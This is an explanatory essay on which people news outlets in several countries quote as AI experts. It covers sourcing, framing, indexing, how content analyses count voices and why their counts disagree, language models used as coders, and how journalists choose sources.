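# Who is quoted as an AI expert in the news of different countries

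## What it means to be quoted as an AI expert

Non-specialists get much of their understanding of artificial intelligence from the news. Reporters rely on others to explain what AI systems can do, who gains from them and how dangerous they are, so for each story they decide whom to ask, such as the head of an AI company, a computer scientist, a minister, a campaigner or somebody whose job has changed. Media researchers in several countries have studied those decisions, because a debate dominated by one group may lack what other groups know. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker warn in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025) that on complex issues the people who lead the debate may bring economic interests into it more easily than long-term social ones.

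Even a short, ordinary news story can draw on a mix of sources. On 29 October 2026, Megan Cerullo, who covers consumer and workplace topics for the American broadcaster CBS News, published *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn*. Deepfakes are images, videos or recordings faked with AI, often so that a real person seems to say or do something. The headline attributes the warning to "security experts", and the second paragraph mentions them again without naming them. The summary quotes one of them, a "cybersecurity expert focused on political campaigns", as saying, "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything." The first figure in the story, that fewer than 10% of people can recognise an audio deepfake, comes from a security company called Doppel.

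The story mentions other people without quoting them. Celebrities and political candidates come up because swindlers can copy their voices and faces. The headline presents consumers and voters as the people in danger, but the headline, summary and opening paragraphs don't quote any consumer about a scam or any voter about being misled. Cerullo also speaks in her own voice when she writes in her first paragraph that the technology is "raising concerns" about scams and disinformation, without attributing the concerns to anyone.

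### Sources, speakers and standing

A *source* is any person, organisation or document that a news story quotes or paraphrases. Doppel is a source in Cerullo's story, and a court filing or a payroll study could be one too. A *speaker* is a source who makes a claim in the story, as opposed to someone the reporter only mentions. The celebrities and candidates are not speakers, because Cerullo reports nothing they said. The same person can be a speaker in one story and only mentioned in another. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), a study of AI and employment, cites a May 2025 forecast by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, that AI could wipe out roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Amodei is a speaker in a news story that reports this forecast, but not in one that only lists him among the guests at a dinner.

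*Standing* is a broader notion. A group has standing when journalists treat it as speaking for itself, not only as a topic for others to discuss. The sociologists Ferree, Gamson and colleagues developed the idea in *Shaping Abortion Discourse* (2002), which compares how German and American newspapers covered abortion over almost three decades. They borrowed the word from law, where people have standing if a court will let them challenge somebody else's conduct. In the chapter *Standing*, online since 2009, they point out that a group can have coverage without standing if reporters describe or criticise it but don't give it the chance to interpret events.

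They also report that most journalists would insist their choices aren't arbitrary, because they quote the serious players, meaning people with enough power to affect what happens. That rule is reasonable for covering a parliament, but in stories about deepfakes, journalists following it tend to quote the security company and only describe the pensioner who lost her savings to a cloned voice.

### Frames, and how researchers count them

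A *frame* is a storyline that sets out what the problem is, who is responsible and what should be done. The same layoffs can be framed in different ways. The Star's *Is AI replacing tech workers or providing an excuse for job cuts?* (2026), published in Malaysia, is about technology executives who attribute job cuts to the work AI now does for their companies, "even when there may be more to it". If the executives are right, AI is the cause and the obvious remedy is retraining. If AI is an excuse, the cause is a management decision, and the remedy might be to make companies justify the cuts.

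Friedhelm Neidhardt, who wrote the foreword to the book by Ferree and colleagues, at first doubted that anyone could apply a concept as loose as the frame to thousands of articles, but he changed his mind. He describes a frame as a "thought organizer" that favours some meanings over others. A speaker who adopts a frame can still support any policy, but tends to move towards the policies that fit it better. Neidhardt adds that frames compete only when people voice them. This links frames to standing, because a frame will be rare in the news if its natural advocates are never quoted.

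For AI, Zai and colleagues sort coverage into six general frames, of which the first three below have a side for the technology and a side against it:

- boon and bane, where AI brings either a golden age or the downfall of humanity
- progress, which covers practical help in daily life and, on the other side, deliberate misuse
- economic consequences, from higher productivity to lost jobs
- scientific and technical uncertainty, with AI as a black box or as less capable than its promoters claim
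- ethics and morality, including bias against minorities
- public accountability, meaning calls for laws, education or self-regulation

Cerullo's deepfake story would land, a little oddly, on the negative side of "progress", because that is where they put misuse.

This kind of sorting is called *content analysis*. Researchers choose a set of articles, write rules for categorizing them, have people or software apply the rules, and count the results. Zai and colleagues studied articles on AI published in Swiss, German, British and American outlets between November 2020 and November 2022. They recorded who spoke, in which frame and on which side, once by hand and once with software, and the two sets of counts partly disagreed.

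In Cerullo's opening, Doppel is easy to classify because it is a company making a factual claim. The cybersecurity expert is harder because the summary doesn't give an employer, which could be a firm, a university or a non-profit group. Someone also has to decide whether Cerullo's unattributed sentence counts as a journalist speaking. The celebrities should get no entry, though software that searches for names may well give them one if the reporter names them.

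### Agenda setting and indexing

*Agenda setting* is the effect by which issues that get more coverage come to seem more important to the public or to politicians. Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw published the founding study in 1972. During the 1968 American presidential campaign, they asked 100 registered but uncommitted voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, what concerned them most, regardless of what politicians were saying. The answers closely matched the mix of issues covered over the previous month in the newspapers, magazines and television news available to those voters. Agenda setting concerns which issues people think about, not what they conclude about them. Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount how later researchers extended the theory from the prominence of an issue to the way the news describes it, which brings it close to framing.

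For example, a run of stories about graduates who cannot find work might push jobs above deepfakes in people's list of worries about AI, even among readers who doubt that AI is to blame. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe something similar when they call the fear for entry-level workers a concern "amplified in recent headlines". But this is their impression, because they measured employment and did not test the effect of headlines.

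*Indexing* is the tendency of news to reflect the range of views that powerful institutions already voice. In *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990), the political scientist Bennett hypothesised that editors and reporters at leading American news organisations widen or narrow the range of opinion in their coverage to match the range in mainstream government debate. He tested this on four years of *New York Times* coverage of American funding for the contras, the rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. He also recalls challenging the television anchor Tom Brokaw because NBC had all but stopped covering El Salvador once Congress reached a consensus on it. Brokaw asked what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent.

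Bennett thought it generally reasonable for officials to have a privileged voice, since voters elected them or the people who appointed them. He made an exception for cases where official debate shuts out a stable majority of the public or where officials may be behaving improperly. His hypothesis applies more to everyday policy coverage than to elections, and it should weaken when officials are in disarray. He noted that outsiders usually get into the news through protest or lawbreaking, which puts them in a bad light. If all the main parties in a country agree that it must win a race to build AI, the indexing hypothesis implies that reporters there will rarely quote people who question the race until some legislators begin to question it.

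It is less clear whether the idea carries over to AI, because the powerful institution may be a company. Rasmus Nielsen, then director of the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford, already applies the term to companies in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, where he writes of articles "indexed" to industry products, initiatives or announcements. But Zai and colleagues describe the public debate on AI as largely driven by events, with no election or parliamentary vote to set its timetable, and journalists have more say over who speaks in such debates.

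### The kinds of speaker, and where the borders blur

Most researchers sort speakers by affiliation or role. Company speakers include executives, staff and trade bodies such as the Consumer Technology Association, whose president, Gary Shapiro, gave a keynote on AI at the 2019 Consumer Electronics Show. Academic speakers work at universities. David Reid, a professor of artificial intelligence at Liverpool Hope University, told the BBC that he would rate media reporting on AI at about two out of ten. Government speakers are ministers, legislators, regulators and civil servants. *Civil society* means campaign groups, charities, unions and other bodies that are neither government nor business, such as Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, which often comments on AI. Journalists count as speakers when they explain or judge in their own voice. Citizens speak from their own experience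 as customers, patients, parents or workers.

One list that Zai and colleagues take from earlier research on technology coverage separates scientists from experts. Its other categories are politicians, economic actors, interest groups and ordinary citizens. The separation is hard to improve on, because a professor can be categorized by employer, while an "expert" may have any employer or none. For example, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whose work on what she calls the "AI panic" Nielsen cites, is an independent researcher who doesn't fit very well with either universities or campaign groups.

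An expert's main employer doesn't show all their interests either. A professor may own shares in a start-up that sells the technology under discussion, and if a reporter names only the university, readers may assume the professor is independent. An *industry-affiliated academic* is a university researcher who also works for, advises or has founded a company. Looser ties are common too. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'It's not going away'*, a *Fortune* article, calls Erik Brynjolfsson a "Stanford economist" in the headline and explains that he is building a live dashboard on AI and entry-level work with Nela Richardson of ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. ADP also supplied the records for his study of young workers. A data partnership alone doesn't make someone industry-affiliated under this definition or suggest that the findings are skewed, and the study could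 hardly exist without the payroll data. Still, a cautious researcher would want to know about the partnership before classifying him simply as an academic.

Company executives can also have academic credentials or platforms. Amodei is a chief executive with a doctorate in physics. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, spoke at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) research centre on inequality and work, and MIT Sloan's *AI and jobs* covers his address in the "Expert Insights" section of the business school's website. A reporter who found him there could fairly describe him as an economist, a Google executive or a speaker at MIT, and readers would probably weigh his words differently depending on the description.

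### Three meanings of "expert"

In the plainest sense, an expert is someone qualified in the subject. Hany Farid, for example, studies how to tell real images from manipulated ones. Dartmouth's *Hany Farid* (2013), a staff page that the college keeps up to date, lists a doctorate in computer science, a professorship and decades of research in digital forensics, the examination of digital files as evidence. Anyone can check these qualifications without relying on news coverage.

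Reporters also label people as experts. CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* introduces Farid as "a leading expert on deepfakes and digital manipulation". *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026), from the payments trade publication PYMNTS, calls him the world's foremost expert in his field. Farid's qualifications support the label, but it can be applied too broadly. CBS News also reports his estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake, which requires different evidence than a judgement about one photograph.

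Some articles use vaguer labels. IBTimes UK's *Why Replacing Workers With AI Could Backfire* (2026) presents Keith Spencer as a "career expert" and reports his warning that employers who replace staff with AI may lose money, trust and knowledge. He may well be right, but his stated expertise is in careers, and much of the warning is about company costs and what AI can take over.

Some people become AI experts by being quoted. When the news site Axios asked the economist Jason Furman about AI in October 2026, he imagined running the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which he once chaired, and having to choose between 20 staff and today's AI systems. He said he would "somewhat regretfully and sadly choose the AI systems". His view of the council's work carries weight because he ran it, but he judges the reliability of AI systems as an informed user, and the quotation did not distinguish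 between these two kinds of knowledge. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last* (2026), Furman writes that the reaction was generally negative, even among friends, and that the provocative example he had chosen to start a conversation closed it off. He needed a long essay to supply the reasoning that the one-sentence quotation left out.

In extreme cases, the quoted expert does not exist. In June 2026 Techdirt's *hallucinations* page, which collects posts about material that AI has made up, carried a complaint by Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. Over two months, a site called News-USA Today had quoted five "experts" from the foundation, including a Sarah Chen and a Javier Morales, none of whom exist. Readers had a name, an affiliation and a quotation, which is about as much as most news stories give them.

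Content analysis captures the last of these meanings best. A researcher can record that a story quotes someone, and often that the reporter used the word "expert", but must check separately whether each person is qualified. So a finding that many of the people quoted on AI are academics or executives shows who has standing, without showing how much any of them knows.

### From a quotation to a policy

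Interest in who is quoted rests on the idea that journalists' choice of sources can influence government policy. Over many stories, those choices determine each group's *share of voice*, its proportion of all speakers or of everything they say. Groups with a larger share get more chances to frame the risks of AI, for instance as lost jobs, fraud or the loss of human control. That framing influences which dangers the public and politicians attend to, and therefore what governments regulate, fund or ignore. Zai and colleagues assume something similar when they call the diversity of voices key to judging their effect on opinion and, ultimately, on policy.

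Each step could fail even if the previous one holds, so each needs its own evidence. Executives might dominate the news but disagree with one another, and so produce no common frame. Readers might absorb a frame and still rank AI below housing costs. A government might follow its security services or trade partners and pay little attention to newspapers.

It is also hard to tell which way influence runs. In agenda setting, the news influences the public and politicians, whereas in indexing, the government influences the news. If a country's newspapers quote many people who fear AI-driven fraud, and its government then passes a law against deepfakes, the newspapers may have pushed ministers to act. Or ministers may have been talking about fraud for months, with reporters looking for experts who shared their concern. A large scam could also have prompted both. All three explanations fit the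 same articles and the same law, so telling them apart depends mostly on who raised the danger first and who was still quoting whom when drafting of the law began.

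## How researchers count the voices, and why their counts disagree

Zai and colleagues counted the voices in the same coverage twice, and the two counts differ most over politicians. Politicians make up 3.2% of the voices in the hand count by eleven trained coders and 32.8% in the software count, where they are the largest group. The gap arose without any arithmetic error, because counts like these depend on decisions about which articles to collect, what to count in them and how to sort the people who appear. Readers who see only the final percentage usually can't tell what those decisions were.

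### Choosing the articles

Researchers first choose which outlets and dates to cover. Zai and colleagues took one quality paper and one tabloid each from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland: the *Wall Street Journal* and *New York Post*, the *Guardian* and the *Sun*, *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and *Bild*, and *Tages-Anzeiger* and *Blick*. They used only print editions, to avoid duplicates, and covered 14 November 2020 to 17 November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks after the end date, so their data include none of the coverage that followed.

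The counts also depend on the search words. Zai and colleagues searched a news database for "artificial intelligence" and its German equivalents but left out "AI" and "KI", because the short forms returned too many irrelevant results, such as writers' initials. They therefore missed articles that used only the abbreviation or a product name. Graves-Sandriman (2026), in *A Model of Frame Categories for Analyzing Media Discourse of Emerging Technologies*, searched British newspapers and news sites for "generative AI" and its variants, and required the phrase to appear in the headline or the opening. The search returned 320 hits, or 240 without duplicates. The earliest dates from 13 March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT came out, presumably because reporters wrote about ChatGPT by name before they adopted the technical term. The sample suits a study of how the press treats generative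 AI as a category, but it can't show who first explained ChatGPT to British readers.

A search also returns articles that hardly concern AI. Zai and colleagues found 2,594 articles and kept 1,588. They dropped the other 1,006, nearly four in ten, because these mentioned AI without any storyline, as in an event listing or a remark that some company works in the field. Dropping them makes sense, but it probably affects the result. Business pages often mention firms that "work in AI", so a researcher who kept those articles and counted names would likely report a larger share for industry.

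### What counts as one voice

Suppose a reporter writes an article about a new piece of hospital software. She quotes the chief executive of the company that makes it four times, and his name appears five times. She quotes a professor once and names her once. A health minister's name appears four times, but the reporter gives nothing the minister said. The executive puts forward two frames, the professor one, and the reporter adds two of her own. Here are the shares that this single article would produce under five common units:

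| Unit | Company | Academic | Government | Journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles with at least one such source | 100% | 100% | 0% | – |
| Unique sources | 50% | 50% | 0% | – |
| Quotes | 80% | 20% | 0% | – |
| Mentions of a name | 50% | 10% | 40% | – |
| Frames | 40% | 20% | 0% | 40% |

Even specialists confuse shares of sources with shares of articles. Brennen and Nielsen, in *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018), analysed eight months of AI reporting in six British outlets. Nielsen has since given the main figure as 33% of the *unique sources* coming from industry. The Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), gave the same number as a share of articles: "One third (33%) of articles were based on industry sources". If most articles quote several people, industry could supply a third of all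 the sources and still appear in well over half of the articles. The count of unique sources therefore doesn't show that two articles in three rested on other sources, as someone who read only the press release would conclude.

The press release also reports that 12% of articles mention Elon Musk, whether or not they quote him. His share is 27% in *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*, a summary of worldwide coverage in 2025 by Carma, a commercial media-monitoring firm. But that is his share of the coverage of AI leaders, so articles that mention no leader aren't counted. The two figures would differ even if they covered the same newspapers in the same week.

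Zai and colleagues counted frames and found 6,841 in their 1,588 articles, a little over four per article. Under this rule, an executive who predicts that AI will transform civilisation, save companies money and help pensioners shop counts three times, while a professor who spends six paragraphs explaining why a system is unreliable may count once.

### Sorting the speakers

The coders assigned every frame to one of eight kinds of speaker: journalists, economic actors, scientists, politicians, non-scientific experts, interest groups, citizens, and "law and order", meaning the military and the judiciary. Zai and colleagues added the last group after test coding showed that such people came up often enough to matter. For some analyses they merged non-scientific experts, interest groups and citizens into "civil society", because the separate numbers were small. Civil society accounts for 8.6%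 of frames, but 6.3% come from non-scientific experts and only a little over 2% from the campaigners and ordinary people that the label might suggest.

Speakers with two affiliations are harder to classify. The Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* studied the 300 most cited AI academics in Britain and the United States. The 16% with ties to industry received 64.8% of the group's news mentions. A coder who classifies professors by university would count them all as academics. In the British study, academics made up 17% of unique sources. If half of them had company ties (the true proportion is unknown) and a second coder counted those as industry, industry's share would rise from 33% to more than 41% and academia's would fall by half.

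### Would two coders agree?

To test their sorting rules, researchers have several people code the same articles and compare the results. The percentage of matching answers can mislead when one category is rare. If two coders each mark three of 100 speakers as politicians but never pick the same person, their answers still match for 94% of the speakers.

Kappa is a family of measures that correct for lucky matches. The general form is

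kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

so that 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. A close relative, Krippendorff's alpha, works with disagreement instead: it is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement one would expect from how common each label is. The two coders above disagree on 6% of speakers. If they had scattered the same labels at random they would have disagreed on about 5.8%, so alpha comes out slightly below zero. The problem shows up in real work too. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated 14 classification tasks from political science, and in four of them their three human coders gave the same answer more than 85% of the time while alpha stayed below 0.45.

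Zai and colleagues used Brennan and Prediger's version of kappa, which sets chance agreement at the level coders would reach by choosing every category equally often. With eight kinds of speaker, that is 12.5%. On a test set of 110 articles and 747 frames, they report scores of 0.72 for speakers and 0.70 for frames. A score of 0.72 means that two coders picked the same kind of speaker about three times in four, which is respectable for eleven people applying a complicated scheme. But the gap between economic actors (13.4%) and scientists (11.5%) is small next to the disagreement among coders, so the order of those two groups is less certain than the precise percentages make it look.

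The choice of formula matters most for rare groups. On a yes-or-no question, Brennan and Prediger's version assumes that coders would match half the time by chance, so the unreliable pair of coders above would score 0.88. Zai and colleagues reasonably preferred it because it copes better with unlikely categories, but their single score for all speakers doesn't show how well the coders agreed on the 222 frames that came from politicians.

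Agreement can be low because the coders are careless or because the rules are vague. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the instructions for one task, adding clearer definitions and guidance on mixed cases, and agreement among the same three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. For AI experts, the obvious mixed case is a professor who also has a start-up. If the rules don't cover this case, each coder has to decide how to classify it.

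### Why the software found ten times as many politicians

For the software count, a language model trained to recognise names picked out the people and organisations in the text. The researchers kept only names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, reasoning that a subject is at least doing something. Two of the researchers sorted the names into the same kinds of speaker, with very high agreement (0.91). The computer then searched for these names and counted how often each group appeared in each article.

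The weak step is counting the subject of a sentence as a speaker. In an invented sentence such as "Angela Merkel toured the robotics laboratory", Merkel is the subject but says nothing. Newspapers contain many sentences like this about politicians, who are easy to detect because they usually appear with a title like "president" or "MP". The software therefore counts politicians as speaking when they are only mentioned. It also misses most of what journalists contribute, because they interpret AI throughout their articles but almost never name themselves in the text.

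The choice of denominator also explains part of the gap. In the hand count, journalists accounted for 4,280 of the 6,841 frames, leaving 2,561 for everyone else. Dividing each remaining group's count by 2,561 gives the shares in the second column below, and the same calculation works for the software's figures.

| Group | Hand, all voices | Hand, without journalists | Software, all voices | Software, without journalists |
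|---|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 63% | – | 15% | – |
| Economic actors | 13% | 36% | 19% | 22% |
| Scientists | 12% | 31% | 21% | 24% |
| Civil society | 9% | 23% | 7% | 8% |
| Politicians | 3% | 9% | 33% | 38% |
| Law and order | 1% | 2% | 6% | 7% |

When journalists are included, politicians' share is ten times as large in the software count as in the hand count. Without journalists, it is between four and five times as large. The methods still disagree, because politicians lead the software count and trail far behind in the hand count whether or not journalists are included. Economic actors rank ahead of scientists in the hand count and behind them in the software count. These shares are a better guide than the significance test that Zai and colleagues report, which appears to show no difference between the methods but has a test statistic and a p-value that are inconsistent with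 each other.

The hand count is the most trustworthy measure of who is quoted, because its coders had to decide whether somebody was putting forward a view. Leaving out journalists also suits that question, but it would be wrong for a study of who interprets AI for newspaper readers, since that is mostly reporters. In the hand count, a reporter who repeats a company's talking point without attribution still counts as a journalist, so the 13% figure could understate how far industry's ideas spread.

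Zai and colleagues also pooled all eight newspapers, so these shares don't show whether Swiss papers give politicians more room than American ones do, or whether one country with many articles supplied most of the voices. They didn't set out to compare countries, and they say their outlets don't represent each country's full coverage. They link each kind of speaker to the frames it uses, but they pooled those results too.

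### What never reaches the sample

Some voices are lost when researchers collect articles, before any counting starts. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, gathered online articles from six countries, including India and South Africa, but only in English, which excluded the Hindi and Zulu press. From 178,172 links to recognised news sites, they could download only 31,252 articles (17.5%), because the rest had vanished or were behind a payment or sign-up page. Their sample therefore leans towards outlets that are free to read without signing up. Zai and colleagues used a licensed database and could include the *Wall Street Journal*, so two studies of "the American press" may cover quite different newspapers.

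Press releases are harder to keep out. Allaham and colleagues started with 921,057 links and filtered them using a list of accepted news sites, partly to remove services that distribute company announcements. That filter can't catch an announcement that a newspaper has run as its own story. In interviews for the Reuters Institute, some British technology journalists strongly denied writing from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. Some admitted reusing quotes from releases or from other people's articles. One company statement can therefore become five articles with five industry quotes, and removing identical duplicates won't catch them because each reporter has reworded the text a little.

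It's hard to say how common this is. In a 2022 survey, Press Gazette, a British trade publication about journalism, classed 51 of 100 sampled Mail Online articles as not original, but most of that material came from other publishers, not companies. Fake press releases are better documented. Press Gazette has reported that public relations agencies used AI to mass-produce them, many with imaginary spokespeople, and that mainstream British news outlets published them more than 1,000 times. A careful coder with a good rulebook would record each invented spokesperson as a source.

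### Language models as coders

Hand coding is slow, so researchers increasingly use large language models, which can apply a rulebook to thousands of articles but have trouble finding the sources in a news story. *Measuring Large Language Models Capacity to Annotate Journalistic Sourcing* (Vincent, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the output of six models with students' annotations of 34 articles, which contained 557 statements attributed to a source. The best model found 76.6% of the statements. For statements that a model did find, the best score for identifying the type of source (named person, organisation, document, anonymous source or unnamed group) was 88.5%. The models had the most difficulty with anonymous sources. When someone leaked a document that quoted a named person, the models at first recorded the named person as the source and overlooked the leaker. Such errors skew the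 results because they undercount one type of source and overcount another.

Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones are much better at applying a rulebook. Nakamura and colleagues tested 13 models, some released as late as April 2026, and found that all but the oldest agreed with human coders about as well as the humans agreed with each other. On the clearer tasks, the humans averaged 0.61 on alpha and these models ranged from 0.47 to 0.64. People and models also had trouble with the same texts, which suggests that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous passages and rules. This is good evidence that a current model can replace a graduate student in answering yes-or-no questions about a text's topic or tone. But the tasks did not include identifying who is speaking in a news story, and the human coders had no training or practice rounds, which made them easier to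 match.

Researchers usually check a model's labels by having people label a random sample and comparing the results. Allaham and colleagues did this with 300 items before using OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the rest by type of risk, and the model's F1 score was 0.90. F1 combines the share of the right items a model finds with the share of its selections that are right, and a perfect score is 1.

One good score doesn't show that a count is reliable, because researchers can choose among many models and many ways of wording the instructions. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), at least one combination of model and wording led to a wrong statistical conclusion in 96.3% of the cases tested, and in 66.5% when the choice was limited to the top models of the time. In nearly all cases, at least one combination also led to the correct conclusion. Someone who tried enough settings could reach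 either answer, with or without meaning to mislead, so it helps when researchers fix their settings in advance and repeat the count with a second model.

Nakamura and colleagues also suggest reporting a range when a text can reasonably be classified either way, which would work well for counts of AI experts. If, for example, 28% of sources clearly come from industry and another 10% are professors with company ties, the industry share would be reported as 28% to 38%. Readers could then see how much the figure depends on how the professors are classified.

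### Questions for a headline figure

Suppose a headline announces that "a third of sources come from industry". Several questions are worth asking before repeating it.

- A third of what? Articles, unique sources, quotes, name mentions and frames give different answers, and a study of unique sources may count Elon Musk once per article or once overall.
- Are journalists in the total? If they are, every other group will look small.
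- Did people have to say something to be counted, or was it enough for their names to appear? A high share for politicians is a reason to check.
- Which outlets, in which language, and when? The British figure of 33% describes six outlets over eight months, and it is from 2018, four years before ChatGPT.
- Who qualifies for the group? Carma reports that chief executives made up almost half of all "commentator voices" on AI, which depends on whom the firm regards as a commentator. With academics, ask where the ones with company ties went.
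- Who did the sorting, and how often did a second person or a second model agree, especially about the small groups?
- A third compared with what? Industry can be the largest single group while two-thirds of the sources come from elsewhere, as Brennen and Nielsen's word "plurality" implies. And reporters who write about cars presumably quote a lot of carmakers. Without a matching count for some other technology, a third may be unusual for AI or may be what any new product gets.

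## How journalists choose whom to quote on AI

Researchers have studied how people end up in AI stories mostly by asking journalists. In most accounts, an editor wants a story about something that has just happened, perhaps by the next day, and the reporter contacts a handful of people and quotes whoever replies with something usable. Few journalists describe searching for the best-qualified person.

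Two projects combined interviews of journalists with large counts of names. The first, published by the Reuters Institute in 2019, covers Britain and the United States. The second covers Canada and is part of Shaping AI, a four-country research project. Its report, *Entraîner l'actualité* ("Training the News"; Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, 2023), draws on interviews with 14 journalists and an analysis of 7,244 articles from five publications. Both projects describe the years before ChatGPT and rely on reporters' own accounts of how they work. Those accounts are probably fairly honest, since they include many unflattering admissions.

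### What starts the story

Journalists usually quote the people who caused the event they are covering. Stories about a lawsuit quote lawyers and claimants, stories about a scientific paper quote its authors, and stories about a product launch quote the company. Companies can stage events whenever it suits them, and Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 factsheet found that nearly 60% of the articles in the British coverage it analysed were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives. *From Hype to Reality*, a study by Fermiano and Goerg for the Pulitzer Center, an American non-profit that supports journalism, quotes a specialist in AI policy who made the same point. The specialist complained that a legal scholar with something to say about AI will say it to colleagues and students, because the journalist is "already in the company's conference".

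Journalists also need people to explain the term "AI". One Canadian journalist told the Shaping AI team that novelty works in the media, so the newsroom picked a buzzword nobody knew and asked experts what it meant. Looking back, the journalist thought much of what they had covered wasn't really AI. Blottiere (2022) opens his thesis on the same interviews, *Entre économie politique des controverses et visibilités controversées*, with this recollection. The term may also affect whom journalists quote. *AI hype in journalism*, a research summary, describes a shift from government officials in earlier stories about automation to technology executives once "AI" became the dominant term. The label can't fully explain this shift, because the companies' role in the technology was growing over the same years.

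Whom reporters quote also depends on the section of the newspaper they write for. Dandurand and colleagues could trace sections only for two French-language papers, *La Presse* and *Le Devoir*, where about a third of the AI articles (1,108 of 3,318) ran in the business pages. (Their summary gives nearly 45%, which doesn't match their counts.) Business reporters follow investment rounds and changes of management, so they mostly deal with executives and investors. *La Presse* tried a separate technology section, but advertisers showed little interest, and after a few months the paper moved the coverage back to business.

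Reporters who specialize in AI can start with policy rather than with companies. Roush (2025) recounts in *What's driving AI coverage for Fields of The Verge* that Hayden Field, who covers AI for the technology site The Verge, said her coverage is driven by the industry's effects on society, its power dynamics and regulation. She added that policy was becoming more central because American states were introducing so many bills. A reporter who starts with a state bill will presumably call legislators and campaigners before calling a chief executive.

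### One day to find somebody

A French-speaking freelancer told the Canadian researchers that when an article is due tomorrow, reporters contact someone they can reach today, which means someone already in their contact book. Those people pick up the phone, so reporters keep going back to them. He added that reporters often know what a source will say and call because they need someone to say it.

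He then pointed out that the four researchers on the video call, and others on the project, would spend many months on a question he might have to cover in two days, in a 1,000-word column, for 200 Canadian dollars. He thought his shortcuts were partly laziness and partly efficiency, and that journalists shouldn't take them but do anyway.

Dandurand and colleagues report that Canadian newspapers' revenue fell from 4.9 billion to 1.9 billion dollars after 2008, while the number of full-time journalists fell from 13,500 to 10,500. In Britain, reporters at tabloids and online-only outlets told the Reuters Institute that traffic targets pushed them towards topics they knew would attract readers. A generalist covering AI for the first time has no contacts in the field and will probably borrow names from other outlets' stories.

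Critics of AI lose out at this stage even when reporters know about them. The same freelancer said that journalists call AI ethicists for articles about ethics but wouldn't think of calling one about a new app. Critics who are called may still have little influence on the story. One of Fermiano and Goerg's interviewees described reporters who sense that something is wrong with a product, have no time to find out what, and ask the interviewee to explain quickly "why this thing is bad". The critic gets a line in a story whose subject the company has already decided.

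### Press offices and access

Companies employ people to make reporters' work easier. One British technology journalist estimated receiving at least one email mentioning AI every day. University press offices have become more professional, but the Reuters Institute's researchers doubted that many could match the industry's. A professor who is teaching may miss a reporter's deadline, while a company can prepare a statement in advance.

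Companies also decide which reporters get access. Karen Hao was the first journalist to profile OpenAI and spent time inside the company for the piece. OpenAI then barred her from returning, she told the podcast that accompanies Prospect's *Why AI companies don’t want journalism to exist* (2025). She still wrote a bestselling book about the firm, but few reporters have the time or money to cover a company without access, and the ban may discourage others from writing critical profiles.

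The secrecy also affects independent experts, who can't check a company's claims about a system whose code and data it treats as trade secrets. They can only comment in general terms, which makes their quotations weaker. The industry therefore creates part of its advantage as a source by withholding information.

Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, analysed AI coverage in three leading American dailies and found a generally cautious tone, with more attention to everyday uses than to speculation. The tone was more positive when only developers or vendors talked about their own tools. This fits the idea that including one outside source makes coverage less positive, but it is a correlation, and reporters may not seek a second source for stories that would have been positive anyway.

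Reporters also get information from sources other than companies. Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists from 32 countries in the summer of 2024. Asked for their main sources of information on AI issues, 63% named news sites, 49% academic journals and 31% the technology industry's public relations. The sample is weak evidence for journalists in general, because people volunteered for it and only half had ever written about AI. The survey also covers where journalists get information, which may differ from whom they quote. The reliance on news sites matters most here, because reporters who learn about AI from other news sites also learn there whom to call.

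### The most cited scholars and the most mentioned

The Reuters Institute's 2019 study is still the most careful attempt to work out which academics benefit from journalists' choices. The researchers searched Google Scholar for people with university email addresses who listed AI, machine learning, deep learning or neural networks as their speciality, and picked the 150 in Britain and the 150 in the United States whose work other academics cited most. They then searched 34 British and 80 American news outlets for each name together with words related to AI, from September 1980 to September 2019.

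The ten most mentioned scholars received 76.9% of the news mentions in Britain and 70% in the United States, while more than half of the scholars in each country had none. Academic standing didn't predict who was in the news. The ten most cited scholars got 7.5% of the British mentions and 3.6% of the American ones. Of the 12 people in the sample with more than 30 mentions, nine had strong ties to industry and two were philosophers.

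The researchers estimated how a scholar's citations, field, career length, gender and industry affiliation were each related to the number of mentions, holding the others constant. They used a negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are zero for most people and very high for a few. Industry affiliation was the strongest predictor, while citations had no detectable effect. Industry-affiliated academics had an expected number of mentions 34.6 times that of otherwise similar scholars in Britain and 20.6 times in the United States.

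The researchers warned that those multipliers carry a large degree of uncertainty. A simpler comparison is the average number of mentions per person. In Britain, 20 industry-affiliated scholars received 56.6% of the mentions and the other 130 received the rest, so the industry-affiliated scholars averaged about eight and a half times as many. In the United States, 29 industry-affiliated scholars received 71.9%, or nearly eleven times as many per person as the others. Even these averages depend heavily on a few famous people. The advantage is clearly large, but the figure of 34.6 is too uncertain to rely on.

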